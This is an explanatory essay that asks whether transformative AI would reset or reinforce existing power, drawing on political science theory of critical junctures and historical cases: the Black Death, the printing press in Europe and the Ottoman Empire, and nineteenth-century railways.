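# Is transformative AI a critical juncture or a reinforcer of existing power?

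## What a critical juncture is and how power outlasts a shock

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. Such a change could cause a reset, in which different groups take control and keep it, or reinforcement, in which the incumbents (the people, firms or states that hold power when the technology arrives) use AI to keep or extend their power. The distinction depends on who holds power, not how much they have. If AI let every existing government watch its citizens twice as closely, governments would gain a great deal of power without any reset.

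Political scientists have studied this problem in other settings for decades, mainly using the idea of a critical juncture, a fairly short period in which actors' choices are much more likely than usual to affect a lasting outcome. David Collier and Gerardo Munck (2022), in their *Introduction* to a large collection of work on critical junctures, date the tradition to Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan's 1967 study of European party systems. Collier and Munck trace its roots to Max Weber's "switchmen", who set the tracks along which later action runs. Researchers have since used the idea to ask why some countries are democracies and others dictatorships, why some are rich, and why the order among states differs between eras.

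Path dependence is a process in which earlier choices make it progressively harder to depart from them later. It can end in lock-in, a state in which an arrangement is very hard or impossible to reverse. Formal (de jure) power comes from law and office, while actual (de facto) power comes from wealth, force or organisation. Usually the same people have both, but not always. A landowning class that loses its legal privileges still has its land, money and connections, and can often use them to regain much of its lost power in practice.

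### The Black Death

The plague that struck Europe between 1347 and 1351 illustrates these ideas well because the same shock had very different effects on the many societies it hit. Estimates of the death toll range from 30 to 60 percent of the continent's population, according to *How the Black Death Changed European History*, on the blog Broadstreet.

The plague killed workers but left the land intact, so each surviving peasant's labour was worth more. A tenant whose lord refused better terms could often find another lord, or a town, that offered them. The lords used their formal power to resist. In England, the Crown in 1349 and Parliament in 1351 ordered labourers to work at pre-plague wages and forbade them to leave a master early. English landlords held on fairly well for a generation, and many historians think high grain prices helped them until about 1380. But lords who needed workers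 competed for them. Over the following century or so, serfdom, under which a peasant owes labour to a lord and cannot leave the estate without permission, withered across most of Western Europe. East of the river Elbe, however, lords eventually tied peasants to the land more tightly than before.

### Capoccia and Kelemen's definition

In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen complained that most scholars used the term casually. They defined critical junctures more strictly, as fairly brief periods in which people's choices have a "substantially heightened probability" of affecting the outcome under study. The period must be short compared with the process it starts, and choices must matter more during it than before or after. In ordinary times, economic, cultural and organisational constraints leave even powerful people few options. During a juncture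 those constraints relax, so people have more options and their choices have larger consequences.

An analyst therefore has to specify the institution or relation of power for which an event might be a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen call this the unit of analysis. The Black Death shook the relation between lord and tenant over much of Western Europe but hardly threatened the existence of kings. With AI, the unit might be the market for compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), a political regime, or the order among states. An answer for one of these doesn't settle the question for the others, and much loose talk about AI "changing everything" goes wrong because it doesn't specify the unit.

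Whether a period counts as a juncture also depends on its length. A decade can sensibly count as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one a year later. The longer the period, the more likely it is that old constraints return or new ones form while people are still deciding. Capoccia and Kelemen also distinguish junctures from tipping points. When a cause builds up over decades and then crosses a threshold, the change may look sudden, but there was no brief period in which someone's decision was especially likely to alter it.

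The part of their argument most useful for understanding incumbents concerns cases where nothing changed. They still count a period as a critical juncture, and call it a near miss, if people considered an alternative they could have taken but in the end restored the old arrangement. A researcher who leaves out near misses will study only the regimes that fell and learn little about why others survived. Capoccia's research on Europe between the world wars covers both democracies that broke down and democracies whose leaders fended off extremists. Including the survivors makes it possible to see which decisions mattered.

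Capoccia and Kelemen disagree with economists about what decides the outcome of a critical juncture. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive more or less all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Small accidents, such as a dog running into traffic, tip a few more drivers to one side, and the rest follow until everyone drives on that side. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in much of Europe governments imposed the rule. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and beyond. In politics, then, one should look first at the leaders, officials and judges who are in a position to influence the outcome, and only afterwards at small accidents.

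Their best illustration is Germany in January 1933. The historian Henry Turner reconstructed the thirty days before Adolf Hitler became chancellor and found that the outcome depended on about a dozen men. Turner thought a return to full democracy was no longer possible but a military regime was, because the army could control the streets, many officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi vote was falling. *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia's later survey of the field, makes the general point that earlier conditions fix the range of options and people choose within it. Contingency here refers to that choice, not to randomness.

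### Must a juncture leave a change behind?

Other scholars argue that a juncture must produce change to count as critical. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, define a critical juncture as a major episode of institutional innovation that takes different forms in different cases and generates an enduring legacy. In their words, "no legacy, no critical juncture." Orfeo Fioretos (2023), reviewing their edited collection *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, similarly holds that a juncture is critical only if it left changes that would not have happened otherwise.

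Collier and Munck also distinguish the shock from the juncture. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a shock; the juncture, if Sidney Tarrow is right that there was one, was the remaking of the American legal system that followed. Some shocks lead to no juncture. Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier concluded that the Great Depression did not directly contribute to the political dynamics they had traced in eight Latin American countries. The arrival of a powerful AI model is a shock, but whether it leads to a juncture depends on what legislatures, armies and companies are then free to do about it.

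The disagreement over legacies affects how soon anyone can identify a critical juncture. Kenneth Roberts argued that the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s were a critical juncture for Latin American party systems. Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman answered, some two decades after the reforms, that it was still too early to know. By that standard, nobody could call AI a critical juncture for many years, which would be too late to help the people who have to make decisions about it. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition is easier to apply while events are still unfolding, since one can look for options that powerful people are seriously considering. But it is much easier to assert that those options are open than to prove it. Historians have archives, where an option that ministers discussed and dropped can be as well documented as one they chose. Outsiders rarely have comparable records for a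 company or a government today.

The definitions also treat incumbents differently. Suppose a ruling party nearly loses power in a crisis but survives with everything intact. Under Collier and Munck's definition, the crisis does not count as a critical juncture, and in retrospect the party may look as if it had never been in danger. This is a serious loss of information when the question is who keeps power. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition is therefore better here, and this report uses it from now on. When someone claims that power has shifted permanently, it is still fair to ask, as Collier and Munck do, for evidence that the shift has lasted.

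### Why the same plague had opposite results

A period of open choice does not explain which choice a society makes, so Hillel Soifer's *What is a Critical Juncture?* (2009) separates two kinds of cause. Permissive conditions open the juncture by loosening the usual constraints. Productive conditions then determine the path each society takes. Mass death was a permissive condition because it made labour scarce and the old terms hard to enforce. It cannot also have been the productive condition, because it struck both East and West.

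Dan Slater and Erica Simmons add critical antecedents, which are differences between societies that exist before a shock and shape how each responds to it. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson similarly describe a critical juncture as a major event that upsets the balance of power and magnifies small earlier differences between nations. Capoccia accepts that such differences matter but argues that they do not determine the outcome. Under the same background conditions, nobody may mobilise the groups that would gain from a change, an attempt at change may narrowly fail, or bargaining may end in a result that none of the parties wanted.

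The debate over eastern serfdom shows how these distinctions apply to evidence. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar proposed that scarce labour caused serfdom. Where land is plentiful and workers are few, free labour is expensive, so lords have the most to gain from compulsion. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a working paper on plagues and serfdom in the Baltics, follows the debate from Domar to Robert Brenner, who objected in 1976 that regions with comparable shares of plague deaths had gone in opposite directions. This objection is strong, because a cause that two regions share cannot explain a difference between them. Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky revised the theory in 2011 by giving scarcity two opposing effects. It makes coercion more profitable for the lord, but it also makes leaving more attractive to the peasant, provided that somebody elsewhere will take him in. The result depends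 on how good the peasant's alternatives are.

Sheilagh Ogilvie and Alexander Klein, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested this using 1757 records from 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia. Where there was more land for each worker, lords extracted more forced labour. They describe the effect as neither huge nor trivial, and it was larger when they counted the labour of draught animals as well as people. They also found support for the idea that serfdom was strong in eastern Europe partly because the towns were too weak to give serfs anywhere to go. Weak towns are a critical antecedent in Slater and Simmons's sense, since without a shock that gave peasants a reason to move, they might have made little difference.

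Evidence from German cities supports the same conclusion. Jeremiah Dittmar and Luis Bosshart found in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence* that eastern and western cities were at similar levels of economic development before the plague, although political authority was more fragmented in the West. Afterwards, construction and manufacturing in the East fell by a third relative to earlier trends and to the western path. Institutions of local self-government advanced in the West but not in the East. Agreement among the lords is one candidate for a productive condition. Margaret Peters (2010) links the imposition of serfdom in Eastern Europe and the Middle East to collusion between landlords in *Labor Markets After the Black Death*. If no lord will take in another's runaways, they lose most of their bargaining power, however scarce labor is.

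The dates pose a large difficulty, though, because many of the laws that bound eastern peasants came long after the plague. The Polish diet sharply restricted peasants' right to leave in 1496, about a century and a half later, and the Russian code that bound them indefinitely dates from 1649, about three centuries later. Perhaps the plague did start the process and lords needed generations to organise. Or perhaps later developments, such as the growth of grain exports to the West and the rising strength of noble assemblies, were the main causes. The data on Bohemian villages cannot settle the question, because they date from 1757 and show how coercion varied once lords had established it, not when or why they did so. Dittmar and Bosshart's evidence does favour an early divergence between East and West, but it is about towns. It seems safer to say that the plague opened the relation between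 lord and peasant to change in the West, and that the decisive period for the eastern countryside may have come around 1500 or later. If so, the plague helped create the conditions for a later critical juncture there.

### How a settlement keeps itself in place

The most striking claim about how long the plague's effects lasted also concerns Germany. Death rates there varied widely between localities, according to the University of Virginia's account of the research, so scholars can compare places that lost many people with places that lost fewer. In *Pandemics and Political Development*, Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler argue that where enough people died, labour became expensive relative to land, serfdom became untenable, and communities developed early forms of representative government. They argue that these institutions fostered habits of political participation that parents and neighbours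 passed on for generations. They find that the areas with the heaviest losses gave significantly smaller shares of the vote to the Nazi party in the elections of 1930 and July 1932.

Almost six centuries separate the cause from the effect, so the finding warrants some caution. A third factor may have produced both, a problem David Waldner calls a backdoor path. Trade routes are an obvious candidate, because merchants could have carried plague to a town and also enriched its citizens for centuries afterwards. A statistical study can adjust only for the factors its researchers think of. Still, each step of the mechanism is plausible, and the result fits what Dittmar and Bosshart found about western self-government. The finding is decent evidence that a shift of power can outlast the scarcity that caused it by hundreds of years.

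Economists explain this with increasing returns, where each step raises the payoff of the next step in the same direction. Arthur's drivers are an example, since the more people keep right, the worse an idea it is to keep left. Capoccia and Kelemen describe a political example. The 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community included an article, suggested by a low-level German customs official, that let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. National judges found the court a useful ally in domestic battles and sent it cases. These cases let the court build up a body of law, and litigants saw what they could win with that law and brought more. None of the governments that signed the treaty had foreseen this, and before long the process would have been very hard to stop.

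They contrast this with the rulings of 1963 and 1964 that declared European law supreme and directly enforceable, which lawyers treat as the founding moments. But the court had a standing interest in expanding its authority and a steady supply of cases, so if it had not ruled that way then, it would probably have done so a little later. A decision that someone would have made anyway is a weak candidate for a critical juncture.

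Paul Pierson, who did much to bring the idea of increasing returns into political science, has stressed that power can reinforce itself in the same way. Those who win office can use it to rewrite the rules of the next contest, send money to their allies and withhold it from their opponents' organisations. Opponents who expect to lose stop trying. Eventually there is little visible conflict, and observers may mistake its absence for consent.

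This kind of persistence is easy to confuse with a more fragile kind. Collier and Munck take from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe a distinction between historical causes, whose effects keep reproducing themselves after the cause has gone, and constant causes, which have to keep operating. Latin American workers in isolated mines and oilfields, for example, were often quick to strike, decade after decade. If the isolation continued, it could explain the strikes without any legacy of a founding moment. The same distinction applies to AI companies. If a few firms dominate because chips are expensive, their position lasts only while chips stay expensive. But if early profits funded the next generation of models and helped secure friendly regulation, cheaper chips may come too late to weaken those firms.

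Self-reproduction also does not guarantee permanence. Collier and Munck cite Stanley Lieberson's point that even when each step is very likely to repeat the last, the probabilities multiply, so the chance of an unbroken sequence falls over time. An arrangement with a 95 percent chance of surviving any given decade has about a 60 percent chance of surviving a century and a 36 percent chance of surviving two. Path dependence is common, but lock-in in the strict sense requires a much higher rate of survival than most human institutions have achieved.

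Power can also shift without a critical juncture. Kathleen Thelen, Wolfgang Streeck and James Mahoney have long argued that students of critical junctures see history as sudden jumps between long periods of stability, and so overlook small changes that add up to large ones. New rules can accumulate on top of old ones (layering), people can turn an old institution to a new purpose (conversion), or a rule can stay the same while changing circumstances alter its effect (drift). *Explaining Institutional Change*, a collection that Mahoney and Thelen edited, explains such changes by treating institutions as distributions of power that people never stop fighting over. Serfdom, for example, eroded slowly in parts of Western Europe for a century or two before the plague. Collier and Munck reply that the two kinds of change are compatible and that the interesting question is when each occurs, which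 seems right. Drift deserves particular attention in the case of AI, because a law written for human officials can remain word for word the same while software takes over the decisions it was meant to govern.

### Scoring criticalness

Rival historians often disagree about which of two moments mattered more, and Capoccia and Kelemen offer a formula to make the disagreement explicit. It combines how far the juncture raised the probability of an outcome with how long the effect lasted:

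criticalness = (P1 − P0) / (1 − ln P1) × ln(T1 / T0)

P0 is the lowest probability of the outcome immediately before or during the juncture, and P1 is its probability afterwards. T0 is the length of the juncture, T1 is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. The denominator equals 1 when the outcome is certain after the juncture and grows as P1 falls, so a juncture that leaves the outcome in doubt gets a lower score. The formula uses the logarithm of the time ratio because otherwise any event in the remote past would outscore any recent one.

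For a juncture that lasts two years and an outcome that follows 50 years later, the time factor is ln(25), or about 3.22. If the juncture raised the probability of the outcome from 0.1 to 0.6, the first factor is 0.5 divided by 1.51, or 0.33, and the score is about 1.07. If it raised the probability from 0.9 to 0.95, the score is only about 0.15. The second score is lower because the juncture changed the probability less, even though the outcome was more likely.

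Using the lowest probability as P0 allows near misses to count. Suppose the outcome is the survival of an old regime, and its probability is 0.9 before a crisis, falls to 0.4 at the worst moment, and returns to 0.9 when the crisis ends. Comparing before and after gives a score of zero, but measuring from the low point, with the same durations of two and 50 years, gives about 1.46. By this measure, the crisis was more critical than the one that raised an outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, even though nobody lost power.

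Capoccia and Kelemen call the formula a heuristic device and say they do not expect anyone to calculate scores for real arguments. Nobody can observe the probability that Germany would have become a military dictatorship. The problem is worse for AI, because T1 lies in the future. The formula is useful for catching the common mistake of treating the last dramatic event before an outcome as the one that decided it.

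### When both answers are true

Whether people had a real choice and whether power changed hands are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. After the plague, lords in eastern Europe changed serfdom a great deal rather than just restoring what they had before. The change lasted for centuries, so the episode could meet even Collier and Munck's test of a lasting legacy. Yet the same class ended up on top, with more power than before, so the episode reinforced existing power. It was also a critical juncture if the peasants of 1500 had a real chance of a different settlement, but not if weak towns and united landlords had already made the result nearly certain.

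| | Power moved to other groups | Power stayed with the incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice was open** | Juncture and reset: western peasants gain freedom from their lords after the Black Death | Juncture and reinforcement, or a near miss: eastern lords, if other settlements were possible; interwar democracies that survived their extremists |
| **Choice was not open** | Gradual reset: the slow erosion of western serfdom before 1347 | Reinforcement only: eastern lords, if the peasants never had a real chance |

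## The printing press in Western Europe and the Ottoman Empire

Rulers could try to keep out the printing press, unlike the plague. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 printers were working in about 200 European cities. The Ottoman sultans gave no official backing to printing in Turkish, then written in Arabic letters, until the 1720s. Print helped break the Catholic Church's monopoly on religion in Western Europe, but it did little to change who held power in the Ottoman Empire, even long after the sultans accepted it.

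### Why nobody stopped the European presses

Gutenberg tried to control the invention. Casting the type was the hard part, and it required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, describes how Gutenberg, after a business partner died, sent a servant to dismantle a press and destroy the evidence before the heirs could get hold of it. The first printed manual on making type appeared in 1540, long after apprentices had carried the secret from city to city. A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, so most printers needed a backer. They could print without a licence because printing was a new trade that no guild's rules covered, and princes and the Church largely left it alone for its first fifty years. The price of books fell by two-thirds over that period.

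The Church had little reason to interfere with printing because it was one of the printers' best customers. It ordered prayer books, papal decrees, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, certificates that promised to reduce punishment for sins. Rubin (2011) argues in *Printing and Protestants* that the Church would have struggled to suppress printing even if it had wanted to, partly because many universities lay outside its control.

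Political authority in the German-speaking lands was also divided among the princes, bishops and 65 imperial cities of the Holy Roman Empire, many of which largely governed themselves. A ruler who closed a press in one territory had no power over presses in the next. High transport costs made censorship even harder. Moving 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost about as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days, so it was usually cheaper to carry one copy to another town and reprint it there, which no copyright law prevented. The authorities therefore had to suppress a pamphlet in every town where a printer expected it to sell.

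### From pamphlets to city law

Martin Luther circulated his theses against Church abuses in 1517, and printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon published them. Over the next three years, Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies. Print could reach beyond the perhaps 30 percent of townspeople who could read, though some historians have cited low literacy as a reason to doubt that it mattered so much. A typical pamphlet was about eight pages long, cheap and easy to hide, and one literate person could read it aloud to a crowd. Many early converts were priests, who could repeat its arguments from the pulpit.

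Lesser merchants and guild members, whom a few rich families had shut out of city government, then organised marches and committees to demand reform. From the 1520s, councils that agreed or gave way passed church ordinances, laws that reorganised worship, poor relief and schooling. Towns that accepted the Reformation generally stripped the clergy of their old privileges and took or destroyed the Church's wealth. Fifty of the 65 imperial cities accepted it, at least for a time. The ordinances had lasting effects. In *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development*, Dittmar and Meisenzahl found that cities with these laws grew faster over the next 200 years.

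### Distance from Mainz

This account is plausible, but it is hard to show that printing caused any of it. Printers went to large cities with universities or bishops, and those cities might have grown faster, or been slower to turn Protestant, even without a press. Dittmar therefore used distance from Mainz as what statisticians call an instrument, a source of variation in which cities got presses early that had nothing to do with their prospects. Gutenberg's former associates carried the secret of type with them, so cities near Mainz were more likely to have a press by 1500 than similar cities further away. If distance from Mainz affected a city only through its chance of getting a press, then later differences between near and far cities must come from printing.

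Among 410 cities, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of distance lowered the chance of a press by about 0.06 and growth between 1500 and 1600 by about 0.03. The estimate is the second effect divided by the first, or about 0.5. Dittmar's more exact figure is 0.58, which means that early print cities grew 78 percentage points more than they would have otherwise. A direct comparison, adjusted for factors such as ports, rivers and universities, gives only about 20 points.

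Several checks support the method. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth in the century before printing spread. When Dittmar replaced distance from Mainz with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, he found no significant effect. After 1517, as the secret of printing spread, German-speaking cities near Mainz were no longer more likely than others to get their first press. But the 78-point figure is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.29, so the 95 percent range runs from about 0.01 (almost no effect) to 1.15 (a city three times as large). The growth advantage was also concentrated in ports, where merchants could profit most from printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. One of the key comparisons includes only 16 ports with early presses.

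Rubin used the same instrument to study religion. Having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The published version (2014) reports an effect of at least 29 points by 1600. Without the instrument, Rubin found no clear effect in 1530 and only 9 to 11 points later. Rubin attributes the difference to cities with bishops, which attracted presses but resisted the Reformation, hiding the effect in a simple comparison.

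The approach fails if being near Mainz mattered for a reason other than printing. Mainz lay in the west of the Empire, where authority was especially fragmented, and fragmentation could have helped Protestants even without a press. This would be a backdoor path like the one that trade routes might create in the plague studies. Rubin adjusted for region, for a city's legal status and for its distance from Wittenberg and Zurich, the bases of Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli. These adjustments address the most obvious alternatives, but not everything that might have varied with distance from Mainz. The results also depend on the statistical model. Under one alternative that Rubin tried, the effect for 1600 was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. In Rubin's sample, unlike Dittmar's, distance from Mainz did not predict city growth in the sixteenth century. On balance,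 the evidence that presses helped the early Reformation is good, but the evidence that they raised its chances by 50 percentage points is much weaker.

### One printer or several

If rivalry among printers made ideas hard to suppress, Protestant writing should have spread most where several printers competed. Dittmar and Seabold (2015), in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, tested this with more than 108,000 books and pamphlets from German-speaking Europe. They classified each religious work as more Protestant or more Catholic based on the wording of its title. One additional printing firm in a city just before 1517 was associated with about 20 percent more Protestant content. The biggest difference was between cities with two or three printers and cities with one or none.

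Lively cities might have attracted both printers and reformers, so Dittmar and Seabold also looked at changes in competition after master printers died. A death could disrupt the established local trade and let new firms in, and its timing was unrelated to a city's interest in reform. The result held, but only 55 of the cities had printing before 1517, so the comparison rests on a fairly small group. In a later summary for the LSE business blog, they add that book prices fell by 25 percent when another printer entered a city's market.

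Cities with more competition among printers were also more likely to adopt Reformation laws, but mainly if they were under a feudal lord. The link was fairly weak in the free cities, which had much more say over their own policy. This suggests that competing presses mattered most where citizens had few other ways to organise. Rulers could also make printers cautious by giving them work. Known official city printers were not among the early advocates of the Reformation, probably because they did not want to lose the council's orders, whereas their competitors had less to lose.

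### Why the Ottomans printed so late

The Ottomans knew about printing early. David and Samuel Nahmias, two Jewish brothers, opened a press in Constantinople in the late 1400s, according to Khabar Keslan's *Pluralism's Imprint*, and other minorities later had presses. But the empire lacked an approved press printing in Arabic letters for Muslim readers.

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) points out that the Ottomans adopted guns quickly, so a general dislike of new technology cannot explain their delay in adopting the printing press. The paper attributes the delay to legitimacy, the acceptance of a ruler's right to rule, which makes people readier to pay taxes. The sultans got much of their legitimacy from religious scholars, whose standing depended on their control of learning. Cheap books threatened that control, while guns strengthened the army,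 which also supported the sultans. European rulers had begun to rely less on the Church more than a century before Gutenberg, so they had less reason to protect it from print.

The argument has a simple mathematical form:

ruler's revenue = β0 × S0 × θ × e^(γθ)

S0 is what the economy produces beyond its needs, and β0 sets the share the ruler can collect. θ measures how much the new technology is used, from 1 (not at all) to a maximum, where the economy produces the most. γ is the technology's effect on legitimacy, and is negative if the technology undermines it. When γ is negative, revenue peaks where θ equals −1/γ.

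Suppose unrestricted printing would double output, so the maximum θ is 2. If γ is −0.4, the peak is at 2.5, above the maximum, so the ruler allows unrestricted printing. If γ is −0.8, the peak is at 1.25, and the ruler permits only a quarter of the possible gain. If γ is −1.2, the peak is below 1, and the ruler bans printing. A ruler can therefore lose by allowing a technology that would make the country richer, and some European rulers later resisted industry for similar reasons. On this account, the Ottomans accepted printing in the eighteenth century because other sources of legitimacy had emerged by then, which moved γ closer to zero.

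The theory's weakness is that nobody can measure γ. This makes it easy to argue in a circle, inferring γ from the ruler's decision and then using it to explain the same decision. The contrast with guns helps because it tests the theory on a second technology, but there are at least three reasons for doubt.

Many histories say that Bayezid II in 1485 and Selim I in 1515 forbade Muslims to print. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traced the claim to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. No such decree survives, although *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) notes that this proves little unless many other decrees from the period do survive. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* calls the bans unfounded and reports that Murad III (ruled 1574-1595) issued an edict allowing the sale of an Arabic edition of Euclid printed in Rome. The edict suggests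 that Murad did not fear all printed Arabic, but it does not refute the legitimacy argument, because a geometry book hardly threatened the scholars.

Weak demand is another possible explanation. In 1727 Ahmed III issued a decree listing ten benefits of printing, and Ibrahim Müteferrika opened an official press. Yet Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, regards this press as an accident in a society that was not ready for it, and dates the real start of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. If rulers had been holding back eager readers, one would expect printing to boom once they relented. *Print and the Reformation* (2017) describes how early European printers also had trouble finding buyers, but they could print for the Church. Müteferrika could not print for the mosque, because the decree reserved the Quran and similar religious texts for copyists. Between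 1831 and 1863, traditional and religious titles far outnumbered new ones, according to *The Ottoman printing enterprise*. So the restriction may have caused much of the apparent lack of demand.

The third possibility is that copyists were protecting their jobs. According to Khabar Keslan, they were alarmed in the 1720s, and the sultan exempted religious works from printing to appease both calligraphers and theologians. But the scribes' guild in Paris delayed printing by only 20 years. Ottoman copyists probably could not have delayed it for nearly three centuries unless the sultans also had a reason to help them, or readers had little interest in printed books.

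Legitimacy explains the limits in the decree of 1727 better than it explains the long absence of Arabic-script printing before it. There is also little evidence that any sultan around 1500 seriously considered an Arabic-script press and rejected it, so the early Ottoman case does not count even as a near miss.

### Licences, privileges and censors

European authorities eventually learned to regulate print. The papacy issued its first general Index of Forbidden Books in 1559. In 1557 the English Crown gave the Stationers' Company, London's book trade guild, a near-monopoly on printing and the power to search for illegal presses. German city ordinances combined censorship with guild restrictions and rules on reprinting, according to Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive. Leipzig had a booksellers' society by 1595. Venice founded a similar body in 1567 and made membership compulsory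 for the whole trade in 1653.

Printers often welcomed these rules. A privilege, the exclusive right to print a given work, protected them from competitors who copied their books. It also gave them something to lose if they offended the authorities. Governments in effect traded protection for obedience, which was easier than tracking down individual pamphlets and reduced the competition that had made printers hard to control.

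It is hard to say how well censorship worked. Within one territory, a determined ruler could do a great deal. In the later sixteenth century, the Counter-Reformation won back many Protestant cities in Austria. Rubin's estimates also shrink between 1530 and 1600, but Rubin attributes this partly to politics and to the spread of presses to more cities, so censorship does not explain the whole decline. Control across borders remained weak because a book banned in one state could often be printed in another. In England, Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695. Censorship also did not restore the Catholic Church's old monopoly. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 halted the spread of Protestantism in the Empire but gave it a secure place in law.

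### Where power moved

The critical juncture in the German cities came between about 1517 and 1555, two generations after the invention of the printing press. Scattered presses were a permissive condition, because they loosened the Church's control over what people could read. But they did not determine the outcome, since Cologne was one of the largest printing centres in the Holy Roman Empire and stayed Catholic.

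Wherever Protestants won, they reset the relation between the Church and lay governments. Becker, Pfaff and Rubin conclude in their survey of research on the Reformation that it ended the Catholic Church's hegemony in Western Europe. Councils and princes took over much of the power and property that the clergy lost and kept it for centuries.

The result is less clear inside the cities. Merchants and guild members who had no seat in government gained influence by forcing through laws that many ruling families opposed. But we cannot tell from new laws on schools and poor relief who sat on the councils 50 years later. Print mostly reinforced the power of princes and kings who adopted the new religion. Henry VIII, for example, already ruled England and gained control of its church.

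In the Ottoman Empire, print brought no comparable change in the balance of power between the sultan and the religious scholars. *Regulating the Literary Space* notes that the press still belonged to the bureaucracy at the start of the nineteenth century. When printing spread, much of it served traditional learning. By the 1860s, underground printers were producing even the most sacred texts against the wishes of both political and religious authorities. Those authorities had lost some control over the technology but kept their positions.

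## Steam power, railways and the vote in nineteenth-century Europe

A railway needs land, capital and usually a government's permission, so a nineteenth-century ruler could stop one far more easily than a sixteenth-century prince could stop a pamphlet. Britain's rulers let railways and steam-driven factories spread, and over about a century Parliament extended the vote from a small minority of men to all adults. The emperors of Russia and Austria held industry back until around 1850 and shared much less power. The economic gap grew quickly. On Paul Bairoch's index of industrial output per head, which sets the United Kingdom in 1900 at 100, output rose between 1800 and 1860 from 16 to 64 in the United Kingdom, from 7 to 11 in Austria-Hungary and from 6 to 8 in Russia.

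### Why a ruler might refuse a railway

A ruler who taxes the economy would normally want it to grow, but may block a technology that would make the country richer if it also makes the ruler easier to replace. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) call this the political replacement effect in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*. Economists have often explained resistance to new machines by the losses of particular groups, such as landowners whose rents fall. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that this is enough, because a group that firmly holds power can let the economy grow and tax the winners to make up its losses. But it has no such protection if it loses power, since nobody can credibly promise to go on compensating a ruler who has been thrown out.

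Industry can endanger a ruler by enriching manufacturers and merchants, who then compete for office. It can also make unrest harder to police, because new factory towns create grievances in unexpected places, and troops that could have been concentrated in districts known to be dangerous have to cover more ground.

In the simplest version of the model, a ruler adopts a technology if

α × S(adopt) ≥ S(block)

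Here α is the factor by which the technology multiplies output, and S is the ruler's chance of staying in power after each choice. Suppose the technology raises output by 20 percent, so α is 1.2. The numbers below are invented, but they follow from the model's equations for three rulers who differ only in the size of their advantage over rivals.

| Ruler | Chance of survival if adopting | Chance of survival if blocking | Adopting is worth | Blocking is worth | Choice |
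|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage over rivals | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Adopt |
| Some advantage, but not safe | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.90 | Block |
| Completely secure | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Adopt |

A ruler who faces strong competition has to adopt new technology, because people will otherwise choose someone who does. A completely secure ruler adopts it because there is no risk of losing power. Only a ruler between these extremes, with a good position that could be lost, prefers to block it and keep the country poorer. Blocking also becomes more attractive as the private income from holding power rises, as when lords live off the labour of serfs.

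A foreign threat can reverse a ruler's decision to block a technology. Suppose an advanced neighbour may invade, and the ruler in the middle row would escape conquest with probability 0.8 with the technology but only 0.67 without it. Adopting is now worth 0.84 × 0.8, or 0.67, and blocking is worth 0.9 × 0.67, or 0.60, so the ruler builds railways despite fearing them.

### Britain, Russia and Austria before 1850

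Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and Austria's first steam line came only after his death in 1835. His officials had worried since the 1790s that factories would create a class of workers open to French revolutionary ideas, and preferred to keep people on the land. In Russia, Nicholas I came to the throne in 1825 amid a revolt by army officers. According to the economic historian Paul Gregory, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, the Russian state feared that industry would gather rebellious workers in cities and that railways would let them move about.

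Acemoglu and Robinson add that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas, but at least two opened, a short one from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo in 1837 and a much longer one to Moscow in 1851. Nicholas limited railway building but did not ban it. The Prussian government of the same period was also selective, favouring industries with a military use and distrusting railways at first.

British landowners controlled Parliament and could have obstructed industry, but did not. The House of Lords protected their interests, many had money in trade as well as land, and serfdom had disappeared long before, so they had no income from forced labour to defend. They could also make concessions gradually. Aristocrats remained powerful in British governments into the twentieth century.

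Policy in the two empires changed after disasters. Revolution broke out in Austria in 1848, and in the following decade the government freed the peasants from their remaining feudal duties and began to promote industry. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, after which Alexander II freed the serfs and began building railways on a large scale. Japan's rulers began to industrialise rapidly after American warships arrived in 1853. The old fears in Russia proved well founded, because the new industrial workers took a leading part in the revolution of 1905.

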